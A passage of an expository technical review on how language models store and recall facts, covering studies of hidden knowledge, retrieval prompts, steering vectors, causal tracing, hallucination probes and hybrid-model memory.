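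In one experiment, researchers swapped the values between two similar prompts with different answers, leaving the queries and keys alone. The models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt. This fits the proposed roles of queries, keys and values. But an attention head computes its values from the prompt, so swapping them also transfers information about the prompt, which would change the answer wherever the model stored its facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about retrieval from the context than about retrieval from the weights.

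The encoding specificity principle suggests a way to separate the accounts. It predicts that a word that appeared with a fact in training, but is otherwise barely related to it, will be a better cue than a close associate that never appeared with it. Simple spreading activation from the strongest associates predicts the opposite. Researchers could test this with invented facts, because they would control which words the model saw beside each one.

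The reply explains why related facts help and false ones hurt, since both change the cue. It doesn't explain why filler helps, because filler adds no useful cue and seems to work by giving the model more room to compute. It also doesn't explain semantic leakage, because the weights hold no fact about the occupation of an unnamed man who likes yellow. The scientist questions are another problem for it. The models could often state both deciding facts when asked for them separately, and the description contained everything needed to ask for them. They still chose the wrong person, so the cue worked but the models didn't use it properly when two candidates competed.

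The reply explains the false answer about Chicago only by assuming that a sentence denying that the tower is in Chicago adds Chicago to the query. If every nearby word entered the query, whatever its role in the sentence, retrieval would amount to counting clues, as in the one-layer transformer, and would no longer differ from the associative account. To keep the two accounts distinct, a defender of retrieval has to show that the subject and relation affect the answer much more than the other words do. GPT-2 met that condition poorly, since one true sentence could change its answer about where the Eiffel Tower is. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to meet it much better, as it avoided the tempting action in more than 96 per cent of the everyday questions.

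## Can a model hold a fact that it does not produce?

A model that holds a fact it can't state is a problem for the dispositional account but not for the retrieval account. Still, a single wrong answer doesn't refute the dispositional account. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it would survive a fall, and a model can likewise be disposed to name a capital even if an awkward question prevents it from doing so. The problem arises only if a model holds a fact that no suitable cue would lead it to state.

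Hidden knowledge usually means information that a model contains but does not produce when asked. Researchers look for it by using a probe to read the model's activations, or by giving the model more help than an ordinary question provides. In either case, the probe or the help may supply part of the answer.

### Right answers in second place

A model that answers wrongly may still have given the right answer a high probability. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that this happens often, including when the model replies that it is unsure. They propose a measure, Hits@k, that uses the model's most probable candidate answers instead of only its reply to check for the correct answer. They also find that prompts that let a model say it is unsure can suppress correct answers it would otherwise have given with low confidence.

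A high score on such a measure is weak evidence that a model holds a fact when there are few possible answers. A model that has learned only that a country is in Central America could rank the region's seven capitals first, and with k = 7 it would score a hit every time. The result is also compatible with dispositionalism, because a model will eventually produce an answer that has a fair probability if it is asked often enough.

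### Knowing as ranking

One reply to one question is a poor guide to what a model knows. It depends on the wording and on how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, and some questions have several right answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how a model ranks many possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one, and score every answer using information from the model. The degree of knowledge is then

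K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to that way of scoring.

The test for hidden knowledge compares external scores with an internal score. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. One is the probability of generating the answer. Another is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

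The researchers tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was not among them. They trained the probe on different facts, so it could not memorize the answers.

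In one question, Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of a yes when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
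| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, although it scores "Volvo Buses" as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so a preference for answers that repeat part of the question would have helped the probe here.

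The averages are stronger evidence than the example. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, because asking Llama whether a proposed answer was correct worked nearly as well as probing it. A different question could therefore elicit much of what Llama failed to generate, as a dispositionalist would expect.

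### Never in a thousand attempts

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never generated the dataset's correct answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it. A stricter count covered only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the added answer had a probability below 1 per cent. These made up 7.2 per cent of the questions on average. An answer with a 0.3 per cent chance on each attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so most of these answers were presumably rarer than that.

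Gekhman and colleagues' training method is some evidence that the probe didn't supply the answers. For each training question, the correct example was the model's preferred answer, and the incorrect one was sampled with extra randomness. If the probe had only learned to prefer answers to which the model gives high probability, it would have ranked the missing answers near the bottom. It could still have learned some other general sign of a correct answer. The added answer was also the only candidate that the model had not written. To check whether this mattered, researchers could add a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another book's author, and count how often the probe ranked it first.

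Even a perfect probe of this kind measures recognition, because the model has already processed the proposed answer when the probe reads its activations. As with multiple-choice questions about reversed facts, a one-way link from the answer to the subject could be enough for the model to recognize the correct answer. Some of the hidden facts may therefore be links from answer to subject, when the question requires a link from subject to answer.

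The probe also found only a minority of the missing facts. When it chose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent, the rate for the models' preferred answers, to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the correct answer to every list that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent, so the probe still chose a wrong answer for about two-thirds of the questions.

### Recognizing a fact before stating it

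At several points in training, models are better at recognizing facts than at stating them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked this gap in eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. They trained each model on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten differently worded sentences per fact. They then tested whether the model could state the answer, accept it when it was proposed, and reject a wrong alternative. None of these tasks appeared in training.

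Every model learned to judge proposed answers before it could state them reliably. More training closed this gap in most models, but it persisted throughout training in a small Phi model. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither judge nor state answers about poorly documented events. They could judge but not state answers about better documented events, and could do both for the best documented ones.

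A weak link is enough to explain this order. A model can accept a correct pair and reject a wrong one if it scores the first higher than the second, but to state the answer, it must score the right word above every rival. A model could therefore pass the recognition test even if its table is too crowded for accurate recall.

The updates are harder to explain on a simple retrieval account. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models began to produce the new answer instead of the old one, but they accepted both as correct. If a model judged an answer by recalling the stored one and comparing the two, it should have rejected the old answer. Acceptance seems to depend on whether the subject and the answer have occurred together, which is closer to the associative account. For some of the facts, however, accepting both may be reasonable, because a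 disease can have two cures and the new sentences did not deny the old one.

### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues, who found the weakness on reverse questions in newer models, study storage without looking inside the models. They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in a setting like the one in which it probably learned it. They give the model a Wikipedia passage, typically about a hundred words long, that stops just before the answer. One passage describes how three former members of the group Friends Again formed a band with a bassist, and stops before his name. In one version of the test, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question placed at the end. The model does each version eight times with reasoning switched off. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the replies to at least one version are right, excluding any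 the researchers couldn't clearly mark.

The test for whether a fact counts as known is harder. Without the passage, the model must do equally well on each of four questions, two whose answer is the bassist and two whose answer is the band. The table gives the results as percentages of the facts.

| Model | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
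|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

(The first two columns cover encoded facts only. A few facts are missing from the table because the model failed the passage test but answered correctly when it could reason.)

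Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but recalled fewer than three quarters of them without reasoning. The gap was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

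The strict definition of knowing accounts for part of this. A model that always names the bassist when given the band, but can't name the band when given the bassist, counts as failing to recall the fact. Among the larger models, 40 to 50 per cent of failures involved only the reverse questions, and some of these may again be due to missing links.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had encoded but not known without it, and only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach stored facts. Greater variety in the answers would not explain why reasoning also made these models' correct answers more consistent. Difficulty might explain some of the difference in recovery between encoded and non-encoded facts, since an obscure fact is likely to be hard both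 to complete from a passage and to recover by reasoning.

The passage may also help a model to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to select only facts that were hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model encoded just 14.3 per cent of them, so the passages evidently don't make the answers obvious. But a larger model has more background knowledge and could infer more from the same hundred words.

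A dispositionalist can reply more simply that, by this definition, "encoded" and "known" both describe dispositions. A model has encoded a fact if it produces the fact under a strong cue, and knows it if it produces it under several weaker ones. Calderon and colleagues themselves suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right context would elicit. Their results show how much recall depends on the cue, but they can't show that a model holds anything beyond a disposition to respond to some cue.

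### Learning a fact without learning to answer

Invented facts let researchers control the forms in which a model sees each fact. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used synthetic biographies to show that a model could reproduce the text about a person but still fail to answer questions about that person if the training text wasn't varied. They also found that when the original training included questions about some people, the model could answer questions about other people too.

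These failures leave open whether the model learned the facts poorly or never learned to answer in the required form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two possibilities by training models in two stages:

1. Two copies of a model learned the same 1,000 capitals of invented countries. One copy saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw each fact in four further forms, including a question with its answer and "Capital of A: B."
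2. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

The researchers tested 300 of the new capitals. Of the forms in the test, only the original statement had appeared in either stage. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from the main model, Pythia-410M, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
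|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had evidently learned the new capitals, with no detectable difference in how confidently they completed the original statement. Training the statements-only copy on the new facts for four times as long left its score on "- Capital of X:" at zero. It lacked training on other kinds of request, and that training didn't have to involve true facts. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, using the form "Capital of A: B.", the score later rose to 63.9 per cent. When the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, it rose to 90.0 per cent.

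The last few words before the answer mattered most. The statements-only copy scored 94.8 per cent on "- Capital of X is", which differs from the failing request only in its ending. Across fifteen requests that shared at least one final token with the training sentence, average accuracy rose from 2 per cent for those sharing one token to 97 per cent for those sharing four. Placing an unrelated passage before the request made almost no difference.

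By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and natural wordings of their questions. Their models had seen far more varied text, and each fact had probably appeared in many forms. Jang and colleagues used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and acknowledge that the sensitivity they found depends on what a model has already learned about each form.

### One vector for three hundred capitals

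Because the end of the request mattered so much, Jang and colleagues took the model's vector at the last position of "The capital of X is", just before the answer, and put it in the same position while the statements-only copy processed "- Capital of X:". At the best layer, this raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 per cent. A random vector of the same length had no effect, and neither did transferring the vector at the country's name. The reverse transfer, from the failing request to the successful one, reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 per cent.

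Copying the vector also worked when it came from a question about another country, restoring 95.1 per cent of the answers in layer 4. In the same layer, a vector from "The currency of X is" restored 94.6 per cent. Even one from "The weather today is" restored 73.4 per cent there, but only about 2 per cent in layer 6.

The researchers then looked for the part of the vector that restored the answers. They compared prompts of the form "The value of X is" with "The value of X:", and averaged the difference between the two vectors over many countries. The result is a single direction that contains nothing about capitals. Adding it to the vector at the last position raised the share of exact answers from 0.0 to 92.1 per cent for "- Capital of X:" and from 2.4 to 98.3 per cent for "The capital of X:". When they removed this direction from the vector that restored the answers, accuracy fell to 1.0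 per cent. A direction taken from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals.

The result is less clear-cut in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This model answered 60.3 per cent of the list requests correctly without the added direction and 99.3 per cent with it. But when the researchers removed the direction from the full restoring vector, accuracy was still 94.4 per cent, so other parts of the vector could also restore correct answers. For Llama-3.2-1B and a larger Pythia model, they report a similar recovery using each model's own average difference between the two requests. This test is less strict because that difference comes from requests about capitals.

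The researchers also moved the vector during training. They kept the training sentences the same but shifted the vector at the position before each answer towards the one that other forms of request produce. When they stopped shifting it after training, the model answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent after ordinary training and 10.0 per cent after training with random shifts of the same size. The weights had apparently linked each capital to the state the network was in when it learned the fact. This closely resembles Tulving and Thomson's principle that a cue works to the extent that it matches the conditions of learning.

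### What counts as a cue

A dispositionalist can describe the added direction as one more cue. Adding it inside the network has roughly the same effect as changing a colon to "is" in the prompt, and the change in wording alone brings out almost all the capitals. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model using a fact that no prompt has ever elicited, which would be the strongest evidence against the dispositionalist account.

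The researchers used the same direction for all 300 countries, and it came out practically identical when they built it from people's names instead. It therefore can't have told the model which capital belongs to which country, whereas a Wikipedia passage, or a proposed answer that a probe scores, carries information about the particular fact. The information about capitals must have come from the weights, and it was there while the model was scoring zero.

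The experiment also counts against treating each wording as a separate cue with its own disposition. One vector changed the response to about 276 requests, each time to the right capital. The natural explanation is that a part specific to each country combines with a part common to all of them. If so, something inside the model corresponds to each fact, as in the freeze-and-swap experiment, contrary to the dispositional account.

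None of this favours retrieval over association. The models in the single-direction experiments had learned only one attribute for each subject, so there was nothing to select from. The results would be the same if the network simply linked each country to its capital and followed that link only when in the right state. Such a link may explain why a vector from a question about currency still led to the capital. A better test would train models on each country's capital, currency and president, and check whether the same direction restored whichever one the request named.

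The case against the dispositional account would be stronger if a similar vector could bring out the answers that never appeared in a thousand attempts. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so an ordinary prompt might still bring out many of the answers that their probe ranked first. Researchers would therefore first have to try many wordings, long passages and reasoning, and keep only the facts that none of these elicited. If a single vector, the same for every fact, then produced the right answers, a dispositionalist would have to say that a cue can be an internal state that no known text produces. "Cue" could then mean any change to the network, and the claim that a model holds only dispositions would rule out very little.

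## Are recall and association separate mechanisms?

Researchers cannot tell recall from association in a model that has learned only one attribute for each country. The two might work differently when a subject has many attributes, or when the model has learned nothing about it. Several groups have looked for such a difference inside models.

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation to test whether two abilities have separate mechanisms. If one brain injury destroys speech but spares understanding, and another destroys understanding but spares speech, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. A patient who had lost only speech would be weaker evidence, because speech might be the harder task. The equivalent for a language model would be one intervention that stops it recalling facts but leaves its associations intact, and another that does the reverse. A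 difference in activity between recall and association would not be enough to show that there are two mechanisms, because one mechanism can respond more strongly to some inputs than to others.

### Where was Astrid Lindgren born?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or only that people with such names usually come from Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies treated every correct answer as recall. They examined 1,209 facts from those studies that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. A shortcut such as guessing from a name could explain 510 of the answers. A separate check found 365 cases, including some of those 510, in which the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact.

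They therefore sorted the completions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by asking three questions:

1. Does the completion state a fact? A place name after "was born in" does, but "the" does not.
2. Is the model confident? The same answer has to be among its top three for at least five wordings.
3. Could a shortcut explain the answer? The answer may repeat part of the subject's name. The model may give the same country when asked where the name is common. Or it may give the same answer when "he" or "she" replaces the name.

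An answer counts as exact recall if it is confident and correct, concerns a well-known subject, and cannot be explained by any of the shortcuts. For heuristics, the researchers used invented names, which the model cannot have memorized anything about, and kept confident answers that exactly one shortcut explains. An answer counts as a guess if it concerns an obscure subject and the model gives it for only one wording of the prompt. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

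The last column of the table shows the largest drop in the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer when the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject.

| Kind of completion | Example | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of: Singapore | 80% |
| Heuristics | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of: Ukraine | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in: Russia (in fact Berlin) | 40% |
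| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in: the | 7% |

Causal tracing also gave different results across the four kinds of prediction. For exact recall, restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer, as Meng and colleagues had found. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the last position had the largest effect. No position stood out for heuristics.

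Saynova and colleagues conclude that late MLPs at the last position are critical for both heuristics and guesses. For heuristics, they base this on extraction events, which these MLPs produced very often. An extraction event shows that a component's output favours the eventual answer, but not that the answer would change without that component. For guesses, extraction events were rare, and the researchers present the late MLPs' role as a hypothesis that fits the tracing results.

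The average over an equal mix of exact recall, heuristics and guesses again showed the peak in the middle-layer MLPs, even though two-thirds of those completions show no such peak by themselves. An average over correct answers can therefore look like evidence of recall even if the model recalled only some of them.

The patterns were regular enough for a small neural network to identify the kind of completion from a completion's tracing results. Its accuracy was 72 to 78 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

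### Famous people and invented ones

These results show a difference between recall and heuristics, but the subjects in the exact-recall group are all well known, while those in the heuristics group are all invented. The model may process familiar and unfamiliar names differently, regardless of how it then finds an answer. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed prompts about well-known people that the model answers using heuristics.

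The method leaves out the cases in which knowledge and a shortcut lead to the same answer, although these cases were the reason for the study. For example, Astrid Lindgren is famous, so she can't belong to the heuristics group. If the model associates her name with Sweden, the third question excludes her from exact recall as well.

The heuristics group also combines two different shortcuts. In the first, the model favours an answer that doesn't depend on the subject's name. For example, GPT-2 XL answers "Canada" for the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, and it favours the same answer when "he" or "she" replaces the name. In the second, the model bases its answer on the sound of the name. Blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of the first kind of answer and slightly lowered that of the second, so the overall effect averaged almost zero.

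The small fall is odd, since the answer must depend on the name. The researchers blocked nine layers at a time, so information about the name may have crossed in the other layers. They say the small effects need more analysis.

Their filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where no filter detected a shortcut. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Saynova and colleagues left these cases out of the heuristics group, but the exact-recall group could still contain similar ones. Requiring well-known subjects and correct answers makes this less likely. The exact-recall group for GPT-2 XL is also small, with 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts.

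### False answers that depend on the subject

A model can also make a mistake because it has learned a lot about someone. If it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably using a real connection between Obama and the city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce "associated hallucinations", which are false answers that depend strongly on the model's learned associations with the subject. In an "unassociated hallucination", the model produces a plausible answer that depends little on the subject.

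Their experiments did not include questions about cities. They asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. If the answer was wrong, they blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Let P be the probabilities before blocking, Q the probabilities afterwards, and M the average of the two. The measure, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

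JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability both with and without blocking. If there are only two possible answers, for example, the divergence is about 0.01 when blocking lowers the probability of one from 90 to 80 per cent, and about 0.53 when it lowers it from 90 to 10 per cent.

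Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classified false answers above it as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then damaged the model's vectors at the subject or at the last position, one layer at a time. The same places turned out to matter for correct answers and for associated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations were much less sensitive to the damage. Other measurements gave the same grouping:

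- In the middle layers, the subject's vectors were about 5 per cent shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers. For associated hallucinations, they were about as long as for correct answers.
- Attention carried about as much information from the subject to the last position for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and less for unassociated ones.
- At layer 25, the average similarity between the last-position vectors of different questions was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 for unassociated ones. When little information about the person arrives, the vectors mostly reflect the wording that the questions share.

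This evidence suggests that a model produces some false answers through the same process as its correct ones. That would count against a separate mechanism for true recall, but parts of the comparison are weaker than they look because of how the researchers sorted the answers.

### What the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues applied the threshold only to false answers, so every associated hallucination depends on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does. Correct answers fall both above and below that average, and some of those below it may be lucky guesses. The researchers accept that blocking attention strongly affects associated hallucinations because of how they were labelled. They offer the damage to the vectors at the subject and at the last position as independent confirmation.

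Damaging the subject's vectors is a less independent test than this suggests. Those vectors can influence the answer only through attention from later positions, which the researchers had already blocked to label the answers. A false answer that changes greatly when that attention is blocked will probably also change when the vectors are damaged. The test at the last position and the length of the subject's vectors are better evidence, because neither repeats the labelling procedure so directly.

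A person's name may also influence the answer more than anything the model has learned about the person. A model asked to name the father of someone with a Korean name could give a Korean name without knowing who the person is. Blocking attention to the subject would then considerably change the model's probabilities, and the false answer would count as associated. Saynova and colleagues would call the same answer a heuristic.

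Most associated hallucinations probably involve something the model has learned about the individual, rather than only a guess from the person's name. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by how often readers visited their Wikipedia pages. Associated hallucinations made up 1 per cent of all answers about the least popular people and 14 per cent of those about the most popular. If these hallucinations were mainly guesses from names, they should be at least as common for obscure people.

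A fairer comparison would apply the same threshold to every answer, then compare the associated hallucinations with correct answers that depend strongly on the subject. It would also separate the correct answers that hardly depend on the subject, which may have more in common with guesses than with recall.

### What a truth detector detects

Many researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer is true. If correct answers and associated hallucinations arise in the same way, such probes should separate them poorly. Cheang and colleagues tested three probes and two simpler signals that don't require the activations. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the results for Llama.

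| What the detector uses | Correct answers against associated hallucinations | Correct answers against unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vectors | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Checking whether the model gave consistent answers when asked five times did no better than the best probe, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84.

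Even the score of 0.69 may reflect little information about truth. Suppose that half of the correct answers fall below the threshold, and that the rest depend on the subject exactly as much as the associated hallucinations do. A probe that measured only this dependence, and treated strong dependence as a sign of error, would rank every associated hallucination as more likely to be wrong than the first half of the correct answers. Compared with the other half, it would rank them correctly half the time, by chance. It would therefore score 0.75 without any information about which answers were true.

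The researchers also trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions of the unassociated kind. But it declined only 28 per cent of questions that led to associated hallucinations, slightly less than the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind and 23.5 per cent of the unassociated kind.

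A probe that has learned to detect when a model lacks information will therefore give false reassurance about well-known people, because the model has plenty of information about them but gets some answers wrong. Activations may still contain information about whether an answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues' probe for hidden knowledge ranked several proposed answers to the same question, so it could not succeed just by detecting whether the model had information about the subject.

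Cheang and colleagues tested two fairly small models on short factual questions. A model that reasons before answering can compare several facts about a person, and its activations might then contain better evidence of an error.

### Recognizing a name

Whether the model recognizes the subject could explain much of this, and is a simpler property than truth. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for this recognition in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest.

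Researchers calculated how much more often each feature was active for known subjects than for unknown ones, and vice versa. They then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of subject. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented "20 Angry Men". The features that separated known from unknown subjects most clearly were in the middle layers. The feature for unknown subjects was also more often active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

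To test whether the models use these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the models answered questions. Strengthening the feature for unknown subjects made the smaller model decline almost all of a hundred questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known subjects could make the model invent an attribute for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

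These changes were about twice the length of the model's usual vectors at those layers, so the model may have been in a state that never occurs naturally. But when the researchers prevented every part of the model from writing in the direction for unknown subjects, it declined far fewer questions. This result supports the same conclusion without adding such a large vector. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

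The invented answer about Wilson Brown shows that recognition is separate from the attribute, since the model can behave as if it recognizes someone without having anything to recall. But recognition helps control recall by affecting how strongly attention heads attend to the subject. Some of the heads that retrieve attributes attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature for unknown subjects reduced this attention even when the subject was known.

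"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced the path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports a similar arrangement, in which features for being unable to answer are active by default and features for familiar people suppress them. The model gave one false answer apparently because it recognized an author's name and so tried to name one of the author's papers, although it hadn't learned any.

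This suggests another source of associated hallucinations. A familiar name may open the gate even when the attribute is missing, and the model then produces whatever else fits. Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace would have a different cause, a stronger link to the wrong city than to the right one. Both errors depend on the subject, so Cheang and colleagues' threshold can't separate them.

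Recognition would also explain why probes detect unassociated hallucinations so well, if most of these involve people the model doesn't recognize. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict errors, using a smaller Gemma model trained to follow instructions. The best one, which was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This score covers all the model's errors, so it could come mostly from cases where the model lacked information about the subject.

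### Why the two comparisons seem to disagree

Saynova and colleagues report that recall and heuristics work differently, while Cheang and colleagues report that recall and association work in the same way. Both conclusions could be right, because the two groups separate recall from other processing in different ways, so "heuristic" and "association" don't mean the same thing.

| Answer | In Saynova and colleagues' study | In Cheang and colleagues' study |
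|---|---|---|
| Right, about a well-known subject | Exact recall, if no shortcut explains it | Correct answer |
| Wrong, about a well-known subject, but strongly dependent on that subject | Left out | Associated hallucination |
| Wrong, with little dependence on the subject | Guesswork, if the subject is obscure | Unassociated hallucination |
| About an invented subject, based on a shortcut | Heuristics | Not tested |
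| Right only because the name gives a clue | Kept out of exact recall, if a filter finds the clue | Correct answer |

Associated hallucinations, in the second row, are the best test of whether recall differs from association, because the subject is familiar both in these cases and in recall. Saynova and colleagues' study has no such cases. Its heuristic cases are closer to unassociated hallucinations, since the model lacks information about the particular subject in both. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both could mainly be detecting whether the model has learned much about the subject.

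Only Cheang and colleagues' results bear on the narrower question. They show that true and false answers share a route, but not whether that route involves retrieval or association. On the retrieval account, a query can select the wrong attribute, which the same heads would then deliver. On the associative account, the model outputs the strongest associate, which is sometimes the right answer. The results count against a separate mechanism that produces only true answers, but neither account needs one.

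Recall and association may also both contribute to the same answer, so sorting each answer into one category may be a mistake. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, one path leads from features for Jordan to basketball, and another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. Both raise the score of "basketball". Knowledge about Astrid Lindgren and the sound of her name could both contribute to "Sweden". If so, it would be better to ask how much each path added to the answer's score than whether the model recalled the answer.

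### False memories of a word list

The clearest double dissociation so far comes from a different kind of memory, found in some recent language models that combine attention with a recurrent part. Attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, while the recurrent part keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token. Because these are stored separately, researchers can remove either one and keep the other.

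In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had several models read a text, deleted what one of the two parts had stored, and then asked a question. To test for false memories, they used a task that Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott had given to people in 1995. The model reads a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket" and has to say whether "sleep" was on it. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B in per cent.

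| Test | Both parts | Attention only | Recurrent part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a value in a short dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Answers in the language requested earlier | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Wrongly accepts an associated word such as "sleep" | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Wrongly accepts an unrelated word | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first two rows show a double dissociation between finding an exact item and following an earlier instruction about language. The last two suggest that the recurrent part preserves a list's topic but not its exact words. With both parts working, none of the six models in the false-memory test accepted the associated words.

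Attention alone did not always prevent models from accepting associated words that were not on the list. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60 per cent of these words with attention only, compared with 99 per cent with the recurrent part only. But with attention only, it also accepted 56 per cent of unrelated words, so it was mostly answering "yes" too readily. The larger Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29 per cent of associated words with either part alone. With only the recurrent part, it also recognized fewer than half of the words that were on the list.

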